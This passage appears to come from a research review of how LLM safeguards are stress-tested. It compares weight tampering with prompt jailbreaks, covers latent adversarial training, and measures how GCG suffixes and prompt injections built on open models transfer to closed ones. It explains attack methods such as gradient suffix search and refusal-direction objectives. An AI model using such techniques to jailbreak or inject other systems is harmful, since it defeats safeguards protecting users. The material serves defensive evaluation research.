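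Tampering scores that overstate the risk from prompts could still be useful if they ranked the defences correctly. Before any attack, ELM and representation rerouting score about the same, at 0.24 and 0.26. Prompts then recover 14 points from ELM and 2 from representation rerouting, a difference that would matter to a company choosing between them for an API. Tampering also ranks ELM as the weaker defence, but the resulting scores of 0.71 for ELM and 0.66 for representation rerouting make the two look like roughly equal failures.

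Across all eight methods, resistance to prompts has little relation to resistance to tampering. The table is sorted from the strongest to the weakest defence against prompts, and the last column is in no clear order. RMU is second best against tampering but third worst against prompts. The rank correlation between the two attack columns is about −0.16, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Ranking the methods by how much each attack raised accuracy, instead of by accuracy after the attack, gives about +0.31. With only eight methods, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

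Some of the gap between the columns probably comes from weak prompt attacks. GCG ran for only 10 to 50 rounds of token substitutions, which is short for that method, so 0.28 is a lower bound on what text can extract from representation rerouting. A single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those texts cannot have taught the model the hazardous answers, so the knowledge must still have been there. The tampering column is therefore best read as a measure of how much knowledge remains in the weights, while the prompt column is only a first attempt at measuring how much work it would take to extract that knowledge with text.

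### Which tampering attacks resemble prompts

The results look better for tampering tests when Che and colleagues use all 65 models. They tabulated how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's accuracy, then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that can reproduce most of a large table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, which they take as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

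That reading needs qualifying, because the strongest pattern separates the two biology fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. Those two supply the conservative ceiling but behave least like prompts. Perturbing embeddings, perturbing activations, pruning and benign fine-tuning were milder forms of tampering, and their success did track the success of prompt attacks. Pruning and benign fine-tuning grouped most closely with the prompt attacks that use no gradients, and were the only two that still clearly correlated with the UK AISI attack. So a tester who wants a ceiling should fine-tune on relevant material, while one who wants to know which of several models is most exposed to prompts would do better to prune them or fine-tune them on Wikipedia. The less effective attacks were more informative, which fits the arithmetic of the previous section, because we learn little when an attack that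 breaks nearly everything succeeds.

These correlations may overstate how well tampering attacks predict the results of prompt attacks, for two reasons. First, the 65 models come almost entirely from eight training runs, and copies saved from the same run resemble each other. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers not to treat their p-values as formal tests. Second, they measured each rise in accuracy from the model's own starting point. A copy saved early in training has forgotten little, so it has little to regain under any attack, and this alone would make prompt and tampering results correlate. Weighting by the unlearning score reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

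Another analysis handles the first problem better. Che and colleagues tried to predict the worst result that any prompt attack would achieve on a model, using the results of a few other attacks. Each time, they fitted the prediction on seven unlearning methods and checked it on the eighth. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them improved the fit from $r=0.77$ to $r=0.83$. (The accompanying chart labels the quantity $R^2$, the share of variation explained, so the scale is unclear, but the gain is modest either way.)

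Even that gain is partly a result of how the comparison was made. It sets the best four prompt attacks against the best four attacks of any kind, and the second pool includes the first, so its best set cannot do worse. Six prompt attacks, counting the one from UK AISI, make 15 sets of four. Adding six tampering attacks makes 495, and the best of 495 will tend to look better than the best of 15 even if the extra attacks carry no special information. Che and colleagues also point out that their five best sets of three all include a tampering attack, but so do 200 of the 220 possible sets.

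When Che and colleagues predicted the success of the average prompt attack instead of the worst one, adding tampering results did not consistently improve the predictions. The prompt attacks correlated with one another at between 0.78 and 0.97, so the best predictor of one prompt attack was another. The researchers argue that their experiment understates the value of tampering, because a future jailbreak may resemble today's attacks far less than GCG resembles AutoPrompt. That is a fair point, but the correlations were weaker for the UK AISI attack, the closest they had to an unfamiliar jailbreak.

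Predictions also carried over poorly to a different biology test. A model's WMDP-Bio accuracy correlated at 0.64 with its score on a UK AISI biology evaluation. After controlling for this correlation, success at tampering on WMDP-Bio was only weakly related to the UK AISI score, except for pruning and benign fine-tuning.

### Refusals and longer conversations

Suppressed knowledge is a slightly unusual case, because most commercial models know the answer to a harmful question and are trained to refuse to give it. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine published variants of the same Llama model. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth to comply with everything. An automatic grader called StrongREJECT judged the replies.

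Fine-tuning again beat the best of the five prompt attacks, this time on eight of nine models. The exception was the model that already complied. Tampering success did not clearly correlate with prompt success, but nine models are too few to rule out a correlation. Three patterns explained 96% of the variation in this grid, though a figure that high is easier to reach with only nine rows.

Che and colleagues then added Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that works through a multi-turn conversation. Tampering success correlated with Cascade's success, but the tampering attacks did not generally beat it. This is an important exception to the claim that tampering gives a conservative estimate, because API customers can also hold conversations with a model. The claim held for single prompts that had to work on every question, but not for this stronger text-only attack. The inclusion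 argument does not rule this out, because the tampering tests used single requests and did not search over conversations.

All 74 models descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Che and colleagues list as a limitation. An evaluator at an AI company would want to compare models that differ in size, training data and safety training. Nobody can tell from variants of one small model whether the same correlations would appear among such models.

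### Knowing that a working prompt exists

These comparisons cannot supply the error rate from the invented example, how often tampering fails on a model that some prompt can break.

Password-locked models offer a way around this. Their developers train them to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a particular password, so at least one working prompt is known to exist. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) evaluates techniques for drawing out hidden capabilities, and Che and colleagues place it among the studies of password-locked models. Testers can count how often steering, fine-tuning or prompting without the password fails to reveal the hidden ability. The weakness of this design is that the lock is deliberate, so a method might fail against it and still find the accidental gaps that ordinary safety training leaves, or the reverse.

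### Prompt attacks sorted by the access they need

Tampering results mix two advantages of white-box access: a better search and a more powerful intervention. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides data on search alone. Its benchmark includes sixteen prompt attacks that need only an ordinary API to build and four, including GCG, that need signals from inside the model. All twenty produce text prompts. Hong and colleagues tested both groups on the same five open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests and a language model as grader.

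| Model | Average success, API-only attacks | Average success, white-box attacks | Best API-only attack | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 24.8% | 48.3% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 46.4% | 47.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 29.5% | 30.4% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 30.7% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

White-box attacks succeeded 42% of the time on average, compared with 37% for API-only attacks. The strongest white-box attack beat the strongest API-only attack by 1 to 11 percentage points on four models, but did 19 points worse on Qwen3-8B. White-box access evidently helps in finding prompts that work on a model, but someone without it could usually find a prompt attack that worked nearly as well or better. Once Hong and colleagues put defences such as filters around the models, the average success rates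 of the two kinds of attack were almost the same, at 20.8% and 20.9%.

Even the small advantage of white-box attacks on undefended models may not come from better search. Many API-only attacks disguise the request as computer code, reversed text or pictures made of characters, and small models often fail to understand the disguise. This can lower an attack's success rate without making the model safer. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55% of the requests with no attack, but to only 25% on average under the API-only attacks. If we count only the replies that an attack turned from safe to harmful, the averages are 21.2% for API-only attacks and 22.5% for white-box attacks.

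The ranking of the models is the closer parallel to the question about tampering, and here too, results from one kind of attack poorly predict results from the other. Ministral-8B looks the safest of the five models under API-only attacks but the second least safe under white-box attacks. The rank correlation between the two kinds of attack is −0.1, though five models are too few to establish much, and the problem with disguised requests explains some of the mismatch.

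The grading also adds a lot of noise. Hong and colleagues gave a second grader the same saved replies from one attack twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the disguised version. The share it labeled harmful changed by 71 to 87 percentage points. Replacing the helper model that writes part of that attack's prompt raised its success rate against Qwen3-8B from 27% to 61%. With changes this large, a five-point difference between access levels doesn't mean very much.

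### Training against latent attacks

The second approach uses training interventions rather than comparisons. If failures under tampering and under prompts share causes, training a model to withstand one kind of attack should help it withstand the other.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried this with perturbed activations. They state explicitly that they were not defending against an attacker who can reach the activations. They wanted protection from failures that developers had not yet found. Write $f_\theta$ for the layers before the point of attack and $g_\theta$ for the layers after it. For training examples $x_i$ with correct outputs $y_i$, the training objective is

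$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

In each round of training, an optimiser first searches for the perturbation $\delta_i$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most increases the error $\mathcal{L}$ while the weights $\theta$ are fixed. Training then holds $\delta_i$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$ so that the model gives the correct output despite it. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but perturbs the input $x_i$.

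Casper and colleagues already knew that inputs cannot produce many of these perturbed states, which Mishra and colleagues later proved for steering. Casper's group saw this as an advantage of the method, because the extra states might stand in for failures that some untried input would cause. By that argument, the perturbations have to be useful for training the model, but they don't have to match anything a user could send.

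Early results were stronger for images than for text. Casper and colleagues planted hidden triggers in an image classifier, retrained it, and tested it on those triggers and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They scored each method by the area under a curve plotting ordinary accuracy against robustness. Latent adversarial training improved that area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the unseen attacks and for triggers made of pixel patches. For triggers made of natural features, the margin was 1.5%. In a text classifier that detected descriptions of injury, the margins were about 1%. Under some settings, both kinds of training made a language model more responsive to its planted trigger.

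Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, adapted the method to chat models by giving the attacker a target. Each harmful request $x_i$ comes with a refusal $c_i$ and a harmful reply $r_i$. Writing $P_\delta$ for the model's probabilities while its activations are perturbed, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log P_\delta(r_i\mid x_i)-\log\big(1-P_\delta(c_i\mid x_i)\big),$$

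which pushes the model towards the harmful reply and away from the refusal. The defender then minimises the same expression with $c_i$ and $r_i$ exchanged. A further term, computed without any attack, keeps the model helpful on harmless requests.

Che and colleagues' unlearning comparison includes a small independent check of this idea. They trained one set of models with RMU and another with RMU plus latent adversarial training. The best prompt raised accuracy by 8 points on the first set and 7 on the second, and the best tampering attack raised it by 31 and 32. The added training seems to have made no difference, at least for suppressed knowledge. The later work, which is on refusal, has much stronger results.

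### The 2026 results

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare five versions of latent training on three chat models. They argue that earlier versions train against too narrow a range of failures. In one, a targeted attacker keeps pushing the model towards a single prepared reply. Another, ReFAT, uses the steering vector that suppresses refusal, which tends to make the model simply comply. Real jailbreaks cause more varied failures, including responses in role-play, code and other languages.

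Their own method has no target reply. It learns a set of vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$, each of length one, and adds them one at a time at an early layer. For each vector it records $c_k$, the average change this causes at a later layer across many harmful requests. It then chooses the vectors that maximise

$$\lVert C\rVert_*,\qquad C=[c_1,\dots,c_K],$$

where the nuclear norm $\lVert C\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. That sum can never exceed the combined lengths of the columns, and reaches that limit only when the columns are all at right angles. The search therefore favours vectors that have large effects, affect different requests in the same way, and differ from one another. In the outer step the model learns to refuse harmful requests under all of them and to answer harmless ones as before.

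The test used seven prompt attacks, none of which appeared in training. The scores below are StrongREJECT averages over the seven attacks, on a scale from 0 (safest) to 100 (most harmful). The refusal columns give the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Model | Score, no defence | Score, targeted training | Score, target-free training | Refusals, no defence | Refusals, targeted | Refusals, target-free |
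|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

Training the models against attacks that require weight or activation access made them much harder to break with attacks that API customers can carry out. This is the best evidence so far that the two kinds of weakness are connected, because the experiments changed one and measured the effect on the other. ReFAT is a particularly direct case because it trains against ordinary activation steering. It cut the average score on Qwen2.5-7B from 29.4 to 8.9.

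The protection is uneven, however. CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks, scored 23.3 against the undefended Qwen model and still scored between 18.9 and 20.2 after each of the four earlier kinds of latent training. The target-free version reduced the score to 6.3. A model can therefore become robust to one kind of latent attack while remaining almost as vulnerable as before to a family of prompts, and a developer who relied on the latent test would miss that vulnerability.

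Some of the gain may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind, since targeted training made the Llama model refuse nearly four times as many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues partly address this with a controlled test on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on the same refusals with no latent attack and held everything else constant. It learned its training examples fastest but remained far more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Training against a single targeted attack helped somewhat, and training against 64 dissimilar vectors helped as much as using all 512. The latent attacks therefore add protection that extra refusal examples don't, and their variety seems to matter more than their number.

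*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, also trains against simulated attacks, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small added network that steers suspicious activations back towards refusal while the model runs. The paper first shows that a defence trained on known jailbreaks can do poorly against others. A steering defence trained on GCG prompts held GCG to a score of 8.8 on a Mistral model, but averaged 32.3 on five attacks it had not seen. The paper's own network, trained on simulated activations without any jailbreak prompts, averaged 5.3 across all six attacks on the same model.

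Chen and colleagues also measured whether the simulated activations resembled those of real jailbreaks, which bears on the open question of how close prompts come to steered states. For each kind of jailbreak, they found the ten directions in which its activations varied most and checked how much of a simulated activation lay along those directions. During training, this overlap grew and prompt attacks became less successful. They do not claim this proves that one caused the other. The measure uses only the 20 best-matching simulated activations for each jailbreak, and two activations can lie along the same directions and still be far apart. Still, the result suggests that some steered states have more in common with real jailbreaks than readers might expect from the unreachability theorem.

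Models can also become robust to prompt attacks without training against latent attacks. In the same paper, circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting), which involves no latent attacker, resisted prompt attacks slightly better than latent adversarial training on all three models. However, it made the Mistral model refuse 83% of the harmless but sensitive requests.

Most published scores also come from attacks that aren't adapted to the defence. Chen and colleagues reran GCG on the Mistral model with the defence switched on during the search, and the score rose from 7.1 to 12.6. It reached 15.5 when the search also targeted prompts that were hard for the added network to correct. The undefended score was 63.3, so the defence still provided most of its protection, but the first measurement had understated the risk by about half.

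The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the group's two papers give different results for the same baseline, targeted latent training. For Qwen2.5-7B, one paper reports a score of 8.0 against an attack called TAP, and the other reports 17.7. After the same training, Mistral refuses 32.3% of harmless requests in one paper and 4.7% in the other. Different training settings could explain these gaps. Both papers show large drops relative to undefended models, but the smaller differences between rival methods could easily change if another group repeated the experiments.

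The other gap is scale, since all the 2026 results for chat models come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones companies keep behind APIs. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes latent training more efficient, which could make larger tests practical, but it covers only language models used as classifiers and leaves open-ended replies to future work. In their review of earlier work, Hong and colleagues report that larger models are not consistently more robust, although they need fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training. If that holds for latent attacks, the method may transfer to bigger models with a reasonable amount of compute. The finding does not show whether the link between latent and prompt robustness strengthens or weakens as models grow.

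## Transfer experiments from open to closed models

In the experiments described so far, the testers had the weights of the model they attacked. A transfer attack needs only the weights of a surrogate model, which the attacker uses to build a prompt and then tries that prompt on a closed model. If the prompt works there too, keeping the closed model's weights secret did not prevent the attack.

### How a transfer experiment works

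Researchers search for text that makes one or more surrogates comply with a set of harmful requests. They then send the target the same text along with harmful requests and count how often it complies.

The reported transfer rate depends a lot on choices that are easy to miss. Some researchers transfer only the prompts that worked on the surrogate, while others transfer every prompt they found. Some subtract the harmful replies that the target gives without any attack. Some let the attacker try several prompts per request and count a success if any prompt works.

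*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the method used in most of these experiments. GCG searches for a short suffix to the request that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist token replacements, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. It can also search for a single suffix that works on many requests and several surrogates at once.

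### Why text might carry over when activations don't

Models trained on similar data tend to learn similar relations between inputs and outputs, including similar mistakes. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated that the inputs that fool a model fill a connected space of about 25 dimensions, and found that two different models share a significant fraction of this space. They also constructed cases in which these inputs do not transfer. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, a forerunner of GCG, found adversarial strings of text that transferred between models, but all the models they attacked were trained on the same dataset.

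Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why the same shouldn't be expected of attacks on activations. Take a network that turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers and reads off its output as $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. Build a second network that rotates the internal vector and undoes the rotation when reading it:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{T}w.$$

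The two networks give the same output for every input, so any input that fools one fools the other. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the activations, the first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. When $\delta$ is the most damaging vector of its length for the first network, the second network suffers only a fraction

$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^2}=\cos\theta$$

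of the damage, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. For a random rotation $R$ averages zero, and its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 4,096 numbers, as in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that comes to about 1.2% of the original effect, and it is as likely to help the defender as the attacker. By the bound that Gupta and colleagues give, the chance of transferring even a tenth of the effect is less than three in a billion.

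The half of this argument about inputs is true almost by assumption. Real models never compute exactly the same function, so experiments have to measure how similar they are. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on the pixels worked about as well, or slightly worse, on classifiers they were not built for, while attacks on internal layers mostly failed to transfer. Some attacks on the first layer did partly transfer, perhaps because the classifiers still differed little at that depth.

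The next experiment attacked eight language models with soft prompts, which are freely adjustable vectors placed in front of the request. Soft prompts jailbroke the model they were built on, though results varied a lot between runs, and did almost nothing to other models of the same width. They transferred only between models whose internal representations were closely aligned. A steering vector found on an open model would therefore probably be useless against an unrelated closed one, even if its operator let customers inject vectors. An outsider who wants to use one model's weights to attack another needs to produce an attack in text form.

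### The 2023 result

Zou and colleagues built their suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models. They then tested the suffixes on five closed models, with 388 harmful requests they had not used in the search. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
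| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row, which other writers usually quote, allows four attempts per request. That is reasonable for an attacker who can paste four strings into a chat window, but the resulting success rate for GPT-3.5 is roughly double the rate with a single suffix. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any reply complied.

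Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but slightly lowered it on GPT-4. In one run, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the suffix kept improving on its surrogates. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the suffix had become tuned to peculiarities of the surrogates that the targets didn't share.

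Zou and colleagues were also careful about the high figure for GPT-3.5, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which made it partly a copy, or distillation, of one of the targets. Attacks on image models transfer much better between such copies than between independent models. Zou and colleagues suggested making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on those models would succeed more often. They found that suffixes built on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs transferred best, but this was an average over several targets, so it doesn't establish that copying Claude helps against Claude in particular.

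Before publishing, Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack, and they expected their published examples to stop working. This complicates every later replication. If a suffix fails on a closed model, the model may be robust, its developer may have trained it on such suffixes, or a filter may have caught the gibberish. Zou and colleagues already suspected that Claude's chat interface had a filter, which its API seemed to lack.

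### Attempts to repeat it

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, avoided that problem by working mainly with 13 open models, whose training and software they could inspect. They rebuilt suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, graded replies with a trained classifier instead of string matching, and subtracted the harmful replies each model gave without an attack. They scored the suffixes on the requests used to build them, which favours the attacker. Some suffixes transferred to models such as MPT-7B, but the average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling.

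The models that resisted the suffixes had all gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Vicuna and Guanaco had only been trained to imitate good replies. Meade and colleagues also built suffixes directly on the preference-trained models and found no consistent transfer from those either. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa.

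Part of that failure happened before any transfer, because suffixes built on Llama-2-13B raised harmful replies from Llama-2-13B itself by only 4 percentage points. A weak search probably explains some of this. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) broke Llama-2-7B on every request in their test with two newer gradient methods, against 54% for GCG. The newer methods could build a separate suffix for each request, which is easier than finding one suffix for 25 requests, but GCG had the same advantage in this comparison. The experiment by Meade and colleagues is good evidence that GCG doesn't reliably produce transferable suffixes, but weaker evidence about what a better optimiser would find. They say explicitly that transferable suffixes may exist.

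Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 with the original string-matching grader, and saw little transfer to GPT-4. So the 2023 result was real, but it depended on the source and target models.

Attacks through images transferred even less. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to build images that make a model answer harmful questions, and tested them across more than 40 open models that accept images and text. Each image always worked on the model it was built for, usually within 500 gradient steps, but almost never worked on another. Building one image against eight models at once took no longer than building it against one, and the image still failed on models outside the group.

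One explanation they offer is that images leave the search too much freedom. GCG chooses among roughly $10^{100}$ possible suffixes, whereas the number of possible images at the size they used has nearly two million digits, so an image can work on eight models by exploiting separate quirks in each. Gupta and colleagues prefer a different explanation. In most of these models, a small adapter converts the picture into vectors and feeds them to a language model trained on text. The picture therefore affects the language model much as a perturbation of its activations would, and such perturbations shouldn't transfer between models.

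To test this, Gupta and colleagues built text suffixes on pairs of models from the same collection and tried them on 14 others. Some suffixes worked on 100% of requests to a model they had not been built for, others worked on none, and a single suffix could do either depending on the target. Transfer seemed stronger when surrogate and target shared an underlying language model, while sharing an image adapter made little difference. The result supports their account, but a search over text also has far less freedom, which is a condition for transfer in Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation.

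### Results from 2026

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) provides the most recent figures for transfer to closed models. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's instruction, such as deleting a file. Software checks for this by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards.

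Adversarial text was built with GCG on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and sent to seven other models. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that succeeded. "Task-specific" text targets one combination of user task and attacker goal, while "universal" text has to work on many combinations.

| Model | Task-specific text | Universal text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
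| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

Hofer and colleagues transferred only attacks that had succeeded at least once on Qwen3-4B. Their figures therefore apply to an attacker who has already confirmed that an attack works on a local model. Across all the tasks they tried, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B only about 24% of the time.

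Success drops much more between model families than with model size. The universal text kept more than half its success rate on Qwen3-235B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the surrogate, but almost none of it on GPT-5. However, some of the success within the Qwen family may not come from the optimised text. On Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction with no adversarial text worked about 25% of the time in one of the four simulated settings and 20% in another, and the transfer figures don't subtract this baseline.

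Universal text also kept more of its success than task-specific text, 76% against 40% on Qwen3-32B. This is consistent with the overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw, because a string that has to work in many situations on the surrogate is less able to depend on the quirks of one. Adding more surrogates might help for the same reason, and Hofer and colleagues list their reliance on a single surrogate as a limitation. Extra surrogates helped greatly against Claude 1 in 2023, but for Schaeffer and colleagues' images they helped only when the surrogates closely resembled the target.

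Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared three months earlier, report a much higher number. They built one suffix on Vicuna-7B and tested it as an ordinary jailbreak. It succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 8% to GPT-4 Turbo, 6% to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash. Plain GCG succeeded on 30%, 0%, 4% and 0%, respectively.

The 82% figure is for a model from the generation that Zou and colleagues attacked, and the surrogate was again trained on ChatGPT's replies. The newer method did little better than the old one against the three other targets. Xu and colleagues also included the 25 requests used to build the suffix in their test set, which probably inflates the results for all three methods they compared. They graded responses more strictly than string matching would, using a refusal filter, then GPT-4, then a human check.

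These numbers cannot be read as a single trend from 2023 to 2026. GPT-4's 34.5% in the 2023 table and GPT-4 Turbo's 0% both come from single GCG suffixes built on Vicuna models, but the target, the grader and the requests all changed between them. An injected email is also a different test from a harmful question. A model has to act against its safety training to answer a question it should refuse, whereas an agent only has to mistake the attacker's instruction for part of its task, and the action itself may be as ordinary as sending a message. The agent then has to call the right tool with the right details, which makes the attack harder. All the targets in both papers are older than the current flagship models, which may be either more or less vulnerable.

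Still, in several separate results, GCG text built on a small open model rarely works on a recent closed model from another family. Hofer and colleagues cite a public red-teaming competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen all failed on every closed model. They also cite a reinforcement learning method whose developers report high success with transferable suffixes on several frontier models. GCG's poor record may therefore be due as much to GCG itself as to the difficulty of transferring attacks.

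### When the attacker has a close relative of the target

The Qwen results suggest that a closed model is more exposed if outsiders can download a closely related model. A company may sell access to a large model and publish a smaller one from the same family, or it may fine-tune a published model and keep only the fine-tuned weights private. In the second case, attackers have the weights the company started from.

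Schaeffer and colleagues provide the most detailed data on how closely related two models must be for an attack to transfer, though they used images rather than text. They built an attack image on one model and tried it on others that had started from identical weights and received overlapping training data. The graded harmfulness of the other models' replies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. In another test, they attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tried the image on later versions of it. After three passes, harmfulness was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack, so two more passes of ordinary training had removed most of the effect.

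The number of relatives mattered too. When Schaeffer and colleagues built an image against eight close relatives of a target, it worked on that target almost as well as a direct attack would have. The method failed on one target, which had the same starting weights but had gone through an additional early training stage. The researchers had no way to define "highly similar" in advance, so a developer who has fine-tuned a public model can't use the finding to determine how much training is enough to make old attacks fail.

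For text attacks, the difference between the surrogate and the target seems to matter less. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes built only on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, and Hofer and colleagues' attacks still worked across an even larger change in size within the Qwen family. The main counterexample is the Llama 2 failure, where the suffixes often didn't work on the surrogate they were built on. A company that fine-tunes a public model should therefore assume that prompts built on the original have a fair chance of working on its product, unless its own tests show otherwise. It can run those tests through its own API.

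### Turning internal access into ordinary text

An attacker can't send a steering vector or soft prompt through a text-only API, but might convert what they learn from it into words. The most direct way is to optimise vectors at the model's input and then replace each with the nearest real token. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with PEZ, which repeats this replacement throughout the search to keep the result close to real text.

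Zou and colleagues describe breaking a model with unrestricted soft prompts as relatively trivial, but the attack lost nearly all its effect when converted to text. PEZ, which does this conversion, succeeded on 11% of individual harmful requests to Vicuna-7B and none to Llama-2-7B, while GCG, which searches only over real tokens, succeeded on 99% and 56%. On the harder task of making the model output an exact harmful sentence, PEZ failed every time on both models and GCG succeeded on 88% and 57%. The vectors that broke the models most easily had no close equivalent in text. This is a practical version of the gap that Mishra and colleagues proved must exist between steered states and prompts.

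Another approach keeps the search over real text but changes what it aims for. GCG rewards text that makes an agreeable opening likely. A tester could instead reward text that moves the activations away from the direction associated with refusal, or towards the state that a steering vector produces. If $r(x,s)$ is the internal state on request $x$ with added text $s$, and $v$ points towards refusal, the search would try to make

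$$v\cdot r(x,s)$$

small. Such a search could also be limited to fluent sentences, so that the result would read as ordinary language and might pass a filter that blocks gibberish.

This would help settle whether any prompt can push the activations across the same boundary as steering, at least for the models and requests tested. A success would be convincing because the tester could show the prompt, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the search may have stalled before finding a prompt that works. For the prompt to transfer, the refusal direction would also have to play a similar role in the surrogate and the target. Gupta and colleagues' rotated networks illustrate that the two vectors need not look alike, as long as the same words have the same effect on both.

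The search objective can greatly affect transfer, even when it hardly changes success on the surrogate. Xu and colleagues' search also penalized text that led the model to start agreeing and then refuse. With individual suffixes, GCG broke Vicuna-7B on 98% of requests and the new method on 100%, but the new method's universal suffix worked on GPT-3.5 nearly three times as often as GCG's. They also changed how the search picks tokens, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

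### What transfer says about testing the target

Successful transfer shows that keeping weights secret does not prevent gradient-guided attacks. Because the attacker uses the weights of a different model, a company can measure its exposure by building prompts on public models and sending them to its own. Transfer therefore doesn't by itself show that the company should run white-box tests on its model. Those tests help with this threat only if they predict which models are vulnerable to transferred prompts, or for which requests the prompts will work.

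Meade and colleagues' results give some evidence that attacking a model through its weights can show how vulnerable it is to attacks built on other models. Models trained only by imitation were quicker to break with gradients than preference-trained models, and suffixes built on other models also broke them more easily. A developer who ran GCG on its own model would have got a useful warning in both cases. But a developer could predict much of this difference from the kind of training alone, and there were exceptions, such as OpenChat-3.5, an imitation-trained model to which transfer sometimes failed. The test also compares only prompt attacks, so it doesn't show whether steering or fine-tuning the target would have given the same warning.

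Schaeffer and colleagues' images succeeded against every model they attacked directly, but against almost none when transferred from other models. The direct test therefore could not distinguish safer models from more exposed ones, and it would have greatly overstated the threat from an attacker without the weights or a closely related model. An attack built on the target usually works at least as well as one transferred to it, so the direct test gives a cautious estimate of the transfer risk when the search for an attack works properly.

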